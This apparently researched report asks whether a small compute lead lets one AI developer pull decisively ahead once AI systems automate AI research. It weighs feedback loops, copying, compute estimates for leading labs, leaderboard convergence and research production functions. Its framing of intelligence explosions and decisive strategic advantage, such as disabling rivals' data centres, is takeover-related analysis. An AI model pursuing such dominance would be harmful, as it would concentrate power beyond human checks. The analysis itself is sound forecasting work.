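# Do small compute leads compound once AI systems automate AI research?

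## What has to be estimated

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that companies use to train and run AI systems. A developer with more compute can train larger models and test more ideas. This advantage may change in kind once AI systems do the research themselves, because extra compute would then mean extra researchers. Those researchers would build better AI sooner, and the better AI would do the next round of research faster. Economists, forecasters and AI researchers disagree about whether a small lead can grow into a commanding one in this way.

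Suppose AI systems have just become able to do nearly all of the research at two developers, A and B. Both have the same models, the same methods and equally good staff, and the only difference is that A has 20 percent more compute. We have to estimate where they stand relative to each other a year later.

Part of the answer is arithmetic. If A's research runs 20 percent faster all year, A does in ten months what takes B twelve, so after a year A is two months ahead. If 20 percent more compute yields only 10 percent more speed, because the additional researchers duplicate one another's work or wait for the same experiments, A is about one month ahead. How much a two-month lead matters depends on how fast the field is moving. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that better software halves the compute needed to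 train a system of given ability roughly every four and a half months. If B moved at that pace, A's software would be nearly one and a half times as efficient as B's. If research at both had become ten times faster, the same two-month lead would make A's software about 40 times as efficient. This calculation assumes that B doesn't copy A, which would be its easiest way to catch up.

### What compute does in research

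A developer uses compute to train models, to run experiments, and to run finished models for customers and its own staff (inference). Training runs can take three months or more. In experiments, researchers train and evaluate models, often small ones, to find out whether an idea works before they use it in a full training run. Research compute is the part that goes to AI research rather than to customers, so a developer with many chips and many customers may have less of it than its size suggests.

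While people do the research, a developer that buys more chips can run more experiments but still has to hire researchers to think of them. After automation, the same chips can do either job. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough inference compute to produce on the order of 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text about the length of a short word) a day. In a test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the daily output by that figure gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the true number could be about ten times higher or lower. Frontier companies now employ thousands. If B had 20 million automated researchers, A would have 24 million.

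The estimate assumes that a system as good as an expert researcher will need no more compute to run than today's systems, which may be wrong. It also leaves out the compute that twenty million automated researchers would need to test their ideas. Each developer would have to divide its chips between running researchers and running their experiments.

That trade is already visible in a small way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) reports a survey that asked the company's researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents (AI systems that write and run code on their own) for three months. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its headcount. The choice was hypothetical, so the answers are a rough guide at most, but actual use is consistent with them. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents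 a day in October at list prices, 62 percent more than in September.

### The terms

The research-automation threshold is the point at which AI systems can do nearly all the work of AI research without human researchers. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), an account of a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides this work between two jobs. Research engineers write and debug code, monitor experiments and assemble data. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide how much compute each project gets. A developer has crossed the threshold if it could send both groups on leave for six months without delaying its next model.

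Software progress means better algorithms, data and training methods, which get more capability out of the same chips. For example, a developer makes software progress when it reproduces last year's best model with half the compute. Software matters so much in this debate because improvements can take effect quickly. Chan and colleagues observe that a developer can put an improved AI system to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction. If software progress kept accelerating through its own effects while the stock of chips stayed fixed, that would be a software intelligence explosion.

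A's lead over B can be measured as a capability gap or a calendar lag. The capability gap is the difference between their systems on the same date. For example, A's system might complete 80 percent of a set of research tasks while B's completes 60 percent. The calendar lag is the time since A's system was as capable as B's is now. If A's system first completed 60 percent of the tasks in March and B's first does so in May, the lag is two months. The gap can widen while the lag stays constant, as in the opening example, so knowing that B is two months behind is not enough to determine whether the gap is growing.

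A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals if it chose to. A developer would have one if it could switch off every rival's data centres without fear of retaliation, but not if it merely had the best-selling chatbot.

### The two positions and their history

People who expect small leads to grow start from a feedback loop. Chan and colleagues describe AI systems enlarging the research workforce, which then builds AI systems that enlarge it again. They warn that such an explosion might let a state slightly ahead in military research turn its "modest lead" into a decisive one. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, makes a weaker claim on weaker assumptions in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). The company argues that its evidence implies "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never acquires good judgement about which problems to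 work on, because each person would be steering far more work than before.

The argument that small compute leads compound depends mostly on the claim that A, with more compute, is always further along a curve that keeps getting steeper, and that B can't catch up before it matters. Evidence that AI research is speeding up doesn't establish this, because A and B can both go through the same loop and speed up.

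Those who expect leads to stay small point to shared supply limits, diminishing returns and copying. In a scenario it thinks unlikely, Anthropic allows that "chip fabrication, grid expansion, or interconnect bandwidth" could limit progress, and such a shortage could hold back A as well as B. Research also gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. Chan and colleagues cite computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, where a steady rate of progress has taken more and more researchers. Because A is ahead, it meets the harder problems first. Economists capture the balance between a growing workforce and harder problems in a single parameter, the returns to research effort, r. Finally, B can learn from what A has done. Despite their alarm, Chan and colleagues count the spread of capabilities among the things that could preserve checks on power.

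At least one leading developer takes copying seriously. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, examine how far AI was speeding up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that publication "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He acknowledged that commercial caution explains some of the decision. Still, the redactions suggest that part of Anthropic's lead is knowledge that rivals could use soon after learning it, and that Anthropic thinks it can keep that knowledge secret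 for a while.

The argument is much older than these companies. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in a 1965 paper that a machine cleverer than any person could design an even better machine, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He did not consider rival machines, but the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, did so in a 2008 debate on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought that a single project might improve its own system so fast, over weeks or even hours, that other projects would no longer matter. Hanson replied that capable systems come from many modest improvements, which many parties make, trade and imitate, so one project was unlikely to outgrow the rest of the world.

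In *Superintelligence* (2014), which also set out the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom framed this as a comparison between the front-runner's head start and the time AI takes to get from about human level to far beyond it. In past technological races, the head start was often between a few months and a few years. If the transition takes days or weeks, the front-runner has probably finished before the next project begins. If it takes decades, several projects go through it side by side. If it takes months or a few years, Bostrom thought, either outcome is possible. Chan and colleagues' projection falls in this middle range: if returns to research stay at their central estimates and no other bottleneck appears, the pace of AI progress rises tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. A in the opening example is in a weaker position than Bostrom's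 front-runner because it has no head start, and any lead has to come from its extra compute.

### How near the threshold is

By late November 2026, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had claimed to have reached the research-automation threshold, and both said people still directed the work. The highest automation figures are for code. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. At Google, AI writes more than 75 percent of production code, yet only 11.9 percent of proposed code changes involved little human interaction, according to 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进* (2026), a survey of the field on a Chinese business news site. The share of code written by AI is therefore a poor measure of how much research runs without people.

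A better measure is the share of whole tasks that AI handles. In September Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its model research and development. The Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* reports that the company uses "leads" to mean Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. Chan and colleagues date an earlier figure of about 1 percent to March.

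OpenAI measures differently from Anthropic, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. OpenAI gave its September and November reports the same title, *Research acceleration* (2026). In the first, on 6 September, the company announced that it had an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and that it was aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028. The November figures are more mixed than that label suggests. Between March and October, the agents' estimated rate of unaided success rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that take a human two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks that take four to eight. The rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that serves models. OpenAI cautioned that some of the rise may come from researchers' choices about which tasks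 to delegate, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la...* (2026) notes.

People still come up with most of the ideas. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. Infobae reports that some of these researchers developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released with the November report, in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One researcher said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited only people.

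None of these shares measures how much faster the models improve. The best estimate so far comes from METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on a composite of benchmarks have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI assistance. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the 1.9 estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other laboratories' models are included.

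Employees with access to Anthropic's strongest internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, which is far more than a doubling of progress. Self-reports of this kind tend to be too high, and the model was too new to have affected most of the year. But some of the gap probably comes from parts of research that don't speed up when coding does, such as waiting for a training run or deciding what to try next. Those parts will strongly affect how much A can do with its additional automated researchers.

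In the share prospectus it filed in early November, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" its formal condition for AI-driven acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises that condition as capabilities progressing at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its investigation, thinks Anthropic has already met it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed the company's early warning threshold. However, doubling the pace of progress with people in charge is far short of AI doing the research without them.

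METR studied one company, and nobody has published a comparable measurement of its rivals. AI seems to be speeding up development elsewhere too. According to the personal newsletter of therandomarchivist, in *2027*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October that AI was already speeding up the company's training and releases. If all the leading developers accelerate by similar amounts, Anthropic's 1.9 is compatible with a lead that has grown, shrunk or stayed the same.

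### From a compute lead to a verdict

Judging the case of A and B requires six estimates. The first is the size of A's lead in research compute, which can differ a good deal from 20 percent after both set aside compute to serve their customers. The second is how much this lead speeds up A's research, which is 10 or 20 percent in the example. The third is feedback, meaning whether the better AI that A builds speeds up its research by more than the harder problems slow it down. The fourth is leakage, which reduces A's lead and depends on how much of what A discovers reaches B and how soon. The fifth is supply, meaning whether A can use its better systems to get more chips or has to wait for the same factories and power stations as B. The last is decisiveness, the capability gap at which A could overpower everyone else.

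The estimates interact, so a strong result on one can be misleading. Suppose B reproduces every advance six weeks after A makes it. A's lead can then never exceed six weeks of calendar time, however strong the feedback. But if research runs ten times as fast as it does today, six weeks contain more than a year of progress at the current rate, and the question becomes what A could do with that lead before B closes it.

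## How large compute leads are and what they have bought so far

A's 20 percent lead over B was an assumption. Real developers don't publish their research compute, so outsiders estimate it from electricity figures, chip sales and company accounts. These estimates show that OpenAI has far more compute than a small Chinese developer, but they aren't precise enough to show whether it has more than Google DeepMind.

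### Measuring the lead that matters

Developers use chips of very different speeds, so a plain count of chips is misleading. The research institute Epoch AI converts every fleet into H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) defines a fleet's size as the number of chips multiplied by each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, divided by the peak speed of one H100. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. But peak speed is an imperfect guide to how much work a chip does. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, point out that Nvidia's H800 matches the H100's peak speed but has slower memory and slower links between chips. It counts as a full H100-equivalent but probably gets less done.

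Chips also have to be running before they can help research. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) puts Anthropic's outstanding compute contracts at roughly $800 billion, but the company spent only $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, so most of the contracted capacity can't run experiments yet. Even delivered chips may sit in storage or wait for installation. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes a delay of between half a quarter and two quarters from a chip's sale to its first use. On that assumption, Google was running about 3.4 million of the roughly 5 million H100-equivalents it owned at the end of 2025.

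The last step is to subtract the compute used to serve customers, which can reverse a lead. Suppose A has 120,000 H100-equivalents and B has 100,000. A's popular chatbot uses half of A's compute, while B's customers use a quarter of B's, leaving A with 60,000 for research and B with 75,000. B therefore has 25 percent more research compute, even though A has 20 percent more compute in total.

A developer could free some compute for research by turning customers away. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". A developer close to automating research might decide that running more AI researchers was more valuable than serving more subscribers. It would be harder to take back the chips that cloud companies use to sell its models, because the developer may not control them. Epoch AI estimates that how these chips are counted changes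 the compute totals for OpenAI and Anthropic by 10 to 25 percent.

### What the leading developers hold

The table gives the best published estimates, which are for the end of 2025, in thousands of H100-equivalents. They come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) and the explorer's documentation. The last column divides OpenAI's 2025 total by each other developer's. SpaceXAI is Elon Musk's company xAI, renamed after SpaceX acquired it.

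| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval, 2025 | OpenAI's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386 | 1,743 | 1,251–2,185 | – |
| Google DeepMind | 420 | 1,583 | 1,008–2,549 | 1.10 |
| Anthropic | 209 | 1,190 | 842–1,717 | 1.46 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248 | 996 | 606–1,638 | 1.75 |
| SpaceXAI | 203 | 615 | 551–700 | 2.83 |

OpenAI's central compute estimate is 10 percent above DeepMind's, which is half of A's lead over B, and the intervals overlap so much that DeepMind may well have had more. A year earlier, DeepMind had the higher central estimate, and OpenAI had 1.85 times as much compute as Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic both then added a great deal of compute, but Anthropic's grew faster, and the ratio fell to 1.46.

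The estimates vary in quality. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity at the end of 2025, and a separate calculation from its cloud spending gives almost the same fleet size. DeepMind's total is less certain because it depends on how Google divides its chips. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute serves its cloud business. Epoch AI had to guess how much of each half belongs to DeepMind, and estimated 46 percent of Google's total, with a range from 32 to 67 percent. Meta's total is uncertain for a similar reason, because the systems that choose posts and advertisements for its users may take half of its AI chips.

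The main evidence on Anthropic's compute is a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. That would mean OpenAI had about a third more power. Yet OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025, more than twice the $7.33 billion that The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports for Anthropic from a draft of Anthropic's prospectus. The spending gap may be wider because Anthropic's chips are cheaper or because much of its capacity arrived late in the year. The memo's figure may also be biased, since OpenAI had an interest in how its investors saw the competition.

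The gap between the two companies is smaller when compute used to serve customers is excluded. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about equally between research and customers, which leaves roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents for research. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use, up from about 50 percent a year earlier. If the share at the end of 2025 was between those figures, Anthropic had 610,000 to 790,000 H100-equivalents for research, and OpenAI had 1.1 to 1.4 times as much research compute as Anthropic. This calculation treats shares of spending as shares of chips, and the sizes of both fleets are uncertain enough that Anthropic could have been ahead.

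Only partial figures are available for 2026. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, about triple the 2025 figure. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion in the first half, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Those sums suggest that OpenAI is still well ahead. But outside forecasts cited in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) give each company 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year, which would make them roughly equal in power.

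Compute can also change hands quickly. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, one of SpaceX's two large data centres in Memphis, and part of Colossus 2, for $1.25 billion a month. Colossus 1 alone has about 280,000 H100-equivalents, nearly a quarter of Anthropic's whole fleet at the end of 2025. So a single rental contract can supply more compute than A's lead over B. SpaceX also agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google from October.

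Epoch's explorer covers no Chinese developers, so the table has no figures for DeepSeek or Alibaba. Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu), disclosed their spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the two combined, and OpenAI spent even more.

### Where research compute goes

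Most research compute doesn't go into the models that customers use. Denain and Wu compared three companies' spending on research compute with the cost of the final training runs that produced their released models. To estimate the cost of those runs, they took the amount of calculation behind each model, assumed that chips reach only a fraction of their peak speed, and priced the chip-hours at $1.50 to $3.00. Because spending comes before a release, they matched each period of spending to models released one quarter later.

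OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and final training runs took 9.6 percent of it. The share was 12.3 percent at Z.ai, which spent $216 million over a year, and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, which spent $141 million. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model whose training may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without that model, the share is about 12 percent.

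The rest paid for experiments of various sizes, synthetic training data and models that the companies never released. Nobody outside the companies knows how much went to experiments alone. These are shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation, because experiments leave chips idle more often when jobs fail and researchers stop to debug them.

If A and B divide their compute in this way, A will use most of its extra chips to test more ideas and only a small part of them to train a larger final model. That makes A's lead harder to keep, because if B finds out which ideas worked, it can skip many of the experiments that A had to run.

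### Compute beside capability

No developer has publicly kept the lead in AI capabilities, which suggests that compute leads have not turned into lasting capability leads. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the top position passed from one developer to another 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

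The leading developers may still have been unequal. Suppose developer A is always one month ahead of developer B, and each releases a model every four months, with B's releases midway between A's. When B releases a model, A's best public model is two months old. B is only one month behind A, so its new model beats A's and takes the top score. Two months later A releases its next model and takes the top score back, so the top score changes hands every two months even though A is always ahead.

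Frequent changes in which developer has the top model limit how large the lead can be. If one developer stayed three months ahead of another, the second would never reach the top. When a developer overtakes a rival's seven-week-old model, that developer was at most seven weeks behind, provided that both release their models equally soon after finishing them.

Developers with much less compute trail by months. Open models, whose trained weights anyone can download and run, are about four months behind the best closed models on the index. Chinese companies make many of these open models. The Second Thoughts newsletter *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) puts the Chinese lag closer to eight months, arguing that Chinese models do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use.

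These lags are the best evidence that compute matters. Epoch AI concludes that copying and better methods can narrow a tenfold gap in compute but probably can't close it. Tang Jie of Zhipu has said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

Still, a few months is a small lead for ten times the compute. As a crude estimate, suppose that each doubling of compute adds the same number of weeks to a lead. A tenfold gap is 3.3 doublings, so a lag of four to eight months implies roughly five to ten weeks per doubling. A's 20 percent compute lead is about a quarter of a doubling and would be worth between ten and twenty days. The best open models don't all come from companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute, so this estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. It also includes whatever the followers gained by copying, whereas the opening example, in which A gained one to two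 months, assumed no copying.

Among the five large American developers, compute has been a poor guide to who has the best models. xAI and Anthropic each had about 200,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. Eighteen months later, Anthropic was competing with OpenAI for first place, and xAI's owner was leasing a data centre to Anthropic. Second Thoughts interprets the deal as a sign that xAI couldn't make use of the chips, but xAI's owner may also have agreed to it because the rent was high.

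Meta had more compute than either OpenAI or Anthropic at the end of 2024, including a cluster of 100,000 H100s. The largest training run it disclosed in 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000 GPUs, and Meta never released the model. Second Thoughts judged in the spring of 2026 that Meta had yet to produce a cutting-edge general-purpose model, and attributed this to dysfunction and turnover among its leaders. Google is stronger evidence that compute doesn't decide which company leads. DeepMind had about as much compute as OpenAI, yet Epoch AI considered it behind both OpenAI and Anthropic on coding agents in May.

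A bigger training run doesn't guarantee a better model even within one company. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor GPT-4.5.

Anthropic's success in coding may not be another exception, because Anthropic may have used more compute for coding than OpenAI did. In late 2025 and early 2026, according to Second Thoughts, insiders nearly all agreed that Anthropic had pulled ahead in the areas that mattered, and its coding agent was the almost undisputed leader. OpenAI had about one and a half times as much compute overall, but its advantage in research compute was smaller and may not have existed. OpenAI was also spreading its efforts over video, wearable devices, advertising and shopping. No public figures divide either company's research compute by subject, so the idea that Anthropic used more for coding remains a guess.

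The lead didn't last in any case. By May 2026 many insiders were moving back to OpenAI's tools for coding. In October the newsletter writer thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had struggled relative to OpenAI in the third quarter, partly because users disliked several of its models. OpenAI's greater compute may have helped it recover, but better focus would also explain the recovery.

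Compute ratios of up to about three haven't predicted which developer has the best model, while a ratio of about ten has coincided with a lag of several months for the developer with less compute. A 20 percent lead is far too small for its effect to show up in this record.

### Convergence on a leaderboard

In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (November 2026), Raman, Fang and Chen study more directly whether followers catch up. They model developers as players in a contest. Each divides its investment among capabilities such as coding and mathematics, and tries to win as many head-to-head comparisons as it can for the money.

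Raman and colleagues prove that every developer's gap to the leader in each capability shrinks to zero if two conditions hold. First, further investment has to bring ever smaller gains. Second, improvement has to go where the gaps are. Formally, if g is a developer's gap in one capability and Δθ is its improvement in the next period, then g × Δθ, summed over all developers and capabilities, has to be at least β times the sum of g², for some fixed β above zero. The second condition nearly assumes the conclusion, since it requires followers to keep closing a share of their gaps. The first condition is the one that matters for automated research, because if AI systems speed up their own improvement, the leader's next unit of investment could bring more than its last, and the proof would no longer apply.

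Raman and colleagues tested whether a developer's new model improved more in categories where the developer had been further behind. They used data from LM Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. The data cover 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026, in eight categories. They found that new models did improve more where the developer had been further behind. After they allowed for lasting differences between developers and for the quarter of release, a gap 10 points larger was associated with 4.8 points more improvement.

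That result is weaker evidence of catching up than it sounds. Suppose B always stays three months behind A but releases models at irregular intervals. After a long pause, B's best public model is unusually far behind A's, and B's next release is an unusually large improvement. B would appear to be catching up even though its lag never changed.

Between July 2024 and September 2026, the score gap between the leader and the 10th-ranked model fell by 53 percent, and the gap between the leader and the 50th fell by 66 percent. Because one company can hold several places near the top, Raman and colleagues also counted developers and found that the number within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold. On this kind of scale, a model 100 points ahead wins about 64 percent of comparisons.

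So the field behind the leader has become more crowded, at least judging by user preferences. Votes may stop separating models once they all handle ordinary requests well, even if one is much better at research. Raman and colleagues don't relate the gaps to compute, and they caution that their results don't establish what caused the convergence. They also don't report the gap between the top two developers, which matters most for A and B.

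### Reading the record forward

Nearly all of this evidence comes from years when people did the research. Second Thoughts argues that AI tools had little effect on the overall pace of research until recently, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's success must have come from ordinary advantages such as money, customers and talented staff. If so, the frequent lead changes are not evidence against a feedback loop, because AI was contributing too little to research for one to have much effect. Epoch AI, which expects compute to be the biggest factor in who can compete, says that companies able to run more of the best AI systems could extend their lead even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

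Automation could also tie capability more closely to compute. Meta and xAI seem to have wasted much of their compute through poor management and the loss of good people. Once AI systems can choose and run the experiments, a badly managed company may waste less, though it would first need to obtain such systems.

Judging by the record so far, the leading developers will probably reach the research-automation threshold with research compute within a factor of two of one another and public models a few weeks or months apart, unless something changes first.

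The labs' internal models could be further apart than their public ones. In the spring of 2026, many people thought that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good as Opus 4.7, the strongest model Anthropic sold. At the time, Anthropic's engineers were using a better model, Claude Mythos, which outsiders could use only for cybersecurity work. OpenAI may have had stronger unreleased models as well, so the size of any internal lead is unknown.

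The internal lead, rather than the public one, feeds back into research, because a developer's staff and automated researchers work with its best system whether or not customers can buy it. In the earlier example, A was one month ahead and the top score changed hands every two months. If A were instead four months ahead but held each model back for three months, while B released its models at once, the public scores would be the same.

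## How much faster research goes with more compute

A and B cross the research-automation threshold on the same day, and A has k times as much research compute as B. Even before either developer has used its AI to build anything better, A's research runs faster. If speed rose in proportion to the effort a developer puts in, A would be k times as fast. Usually it rises by less, and economists describe the shortfall with an exponent, the parallelisation exponent λ:

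A's speed ÷ B's speed = k^λ

At λ = 1, research speed rises in proportion to compute. At λ = 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times the compute. A 20 percent compute lead then makes research about 9.5 percent faster (1.2^0.5 ≈ 1.095), and a tenfold lead makes it about 3.2 times as fast. The table shows A's speed relative to B's for other values.

| λ | 20 percent more compute | Twice the compute | Ten times the compute |
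|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.06 | 1.23 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.41 | 3.2 |
| 0.7 | 1.14 | 1.62 | 5.0 |
| 1.0 | 1.20 | 2.00 | 10.0 |

The one-month lead in the opening example corresponds to a λ of about 0.5. If λ were 0.3, A would be a little under three weeks ahead after a year, and if it were 0.7, A would be about six weeks ahead.

A's additional researchers will duplicate some of one another's work and will have to read and check one another's results, both of which push λ below 1. Research also proceeds in rounds. If A can run twelve experiments at once and B can run ten, A learns more from each round, but it still has to wait for the results before starting the next. Nobody has measured λ well for AI research, so 0.5 is a convenient middle value that readers shouldn't rely on heavily.

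### More researchers or more experiments

A can use its extra compute to run more automated researchers or more experiments. Models of an intelligence explosion often include only one of these uses. For example, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the compute that runs AI researchers and leaves experiments to future work, though it acknowledges that experiments could hold research back.

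OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite this figure but think research spending on inference is probably still small compared with spending on staff and experiments.

Cunningham and colleagues also show how to use a developer's budget to estimate the value of extra compute. If a developer divides its money sensibly, the last dollar it spends on each input buys the same amount of research. A 1 percent increase in an input then raises research effort by 1 percent times that input's share of spending. For example, a developer that spends 60 percent of its research budget on experiments would get about 6 percent more effort from 10 percent more experiments. If the developer divides its money badly, its spending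 shows only what it believes each input is worth.

As a rough estimate, automation increases the speed advantage from a compute lead by about half, even without feedback. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries are about a third of the cost of training models. Suppose they are also a third of research spending. Before automation, with the same human staff, 20 percent more compute gives about 13 percent more effort and, at λ = 0.5, about 6 percent more speed. After automation, the researchers run on chips too, so A has 20 percent more researchers as well as 20 percent more experiments, and its speed advantage rises to the full 9.5 percent.

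How easily AI researchers can replace experiments hasn't mattered so far, because A has 20 percent more of both. It starts to matter when AI improves, because better software lets a developer run more or cleverer researchers on the same chips but doesn't add chips for experiments.

Economists handle this with a constant-elasticity production function, a formula that combines two inputs into one quantity of research effort. Write K for experiment compute and L for research labour, whether human or AI. If the two matter equally at the start, the formula is:

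effort = [½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily researchers and experiments can replace each other. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and enough researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments. If σ is below 1, they are complements, like taxis and drivers. Adding a thousand drivers without adding taxis hardly increases the number of passengers carried.

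If AI labour grows a thousandfold while experiment compute stays fixed and σ is 2, research effort rises about 266-fold. With λ = 0.5, research then runs about 16 times as fast. If σ is 0.5, effort doesn't quite double, and research runs only 1.4 times as fast with the same λ. Even unlimited AI labour couldn't more than double effort in that case, because the experiments would still take as long as before.

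### Evidence from hiring and spending

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Each observation covers one company in one year.

Their method uses the fall in the price of compute relative to researchers' wages, which was large over the decade. A company that can easily replace researchers with compute should buy far more compute per employee as this happens, while a company that needs both in fixed proportions should keep roughly the same mix. In the simpler version of their model, σ is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise 1 percent relative to the price of compute.

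Measured this way, σ was 2.58, so researchers and compute were good substitutes. With that σ, equal weights and λ = 0.5, a thousandfold increase in AI labour would make research about 18 times as fast.

If an idea has to be tested on a model close to the largest in existence, testing it takes more compute every year, because the largest models keep growing. Whitfill and Wu therefore also estimated σ using frontier experiments instead of raw compute. They counted the number of full-sized training runs that a company's research compute would be enough for. This gave a σ of −0.10. Negative values aren't possible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, additional researchers achieve nothing unless they can run more experiments.

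The estimates conflict because, relative to wages, a unit of computation got cheaper while a full-sized experiment got more expensive. Training runs grew faster than the price of computation fell. Meanwhile, wages became a smaller share of what companies spent. If the relevant input is computation, companies were shifting toward the input that was getting cheaper, as buyers do with substitutes. If it is experiments, companies devoted more of their budgets to something whose price was rising, presumably because they couldn't do without it.

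Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions. The raw-compute version has better data, but adding the size of training runs to the calculation changed the estimate a great deal, which shouldn't have happened if that version were correct.

The data are weak in both versions. The headcounts don't separate researchers from sales and operations staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The research compute figures are worse. According to one press report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied this ratio to every company in every year. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI's final training runs that year cost only about a tenth of what it spent on research compute, which suggests a very different split.

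Whitfill and Wu's fixed ratio would cause problems if the true ratio changed over time, but not if theirs were off by a constant factor. By fixing the ratio, they in effect assumed that the number of frontier experiments a company could run depended only on the ratio and never changed. They then estimated how companies traded those experiments against staff, and they acknowledge that this estimate in particular could be "badly wrong".

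The higher estimate also depends on how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, their raw-compute estimate of σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the result as qualitatively similar, but a value below 1 means the inputs are complements rather than substitutes. At 0.89, a thousandfold increase in AI labour would make research about four times as fast, compared with 18 times at 2.58. The difference is even greater in the long run, because with σ below 1 a software intelligence explosion would be possible only if each discovery made the next so much easier that even a fixed number of human researchers could have set one off, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

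Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call these findings "inconclusive". Chan and colleagues also consider the evidence mixed and say it is unclear whether experiments have to grow as the largest training runs do.

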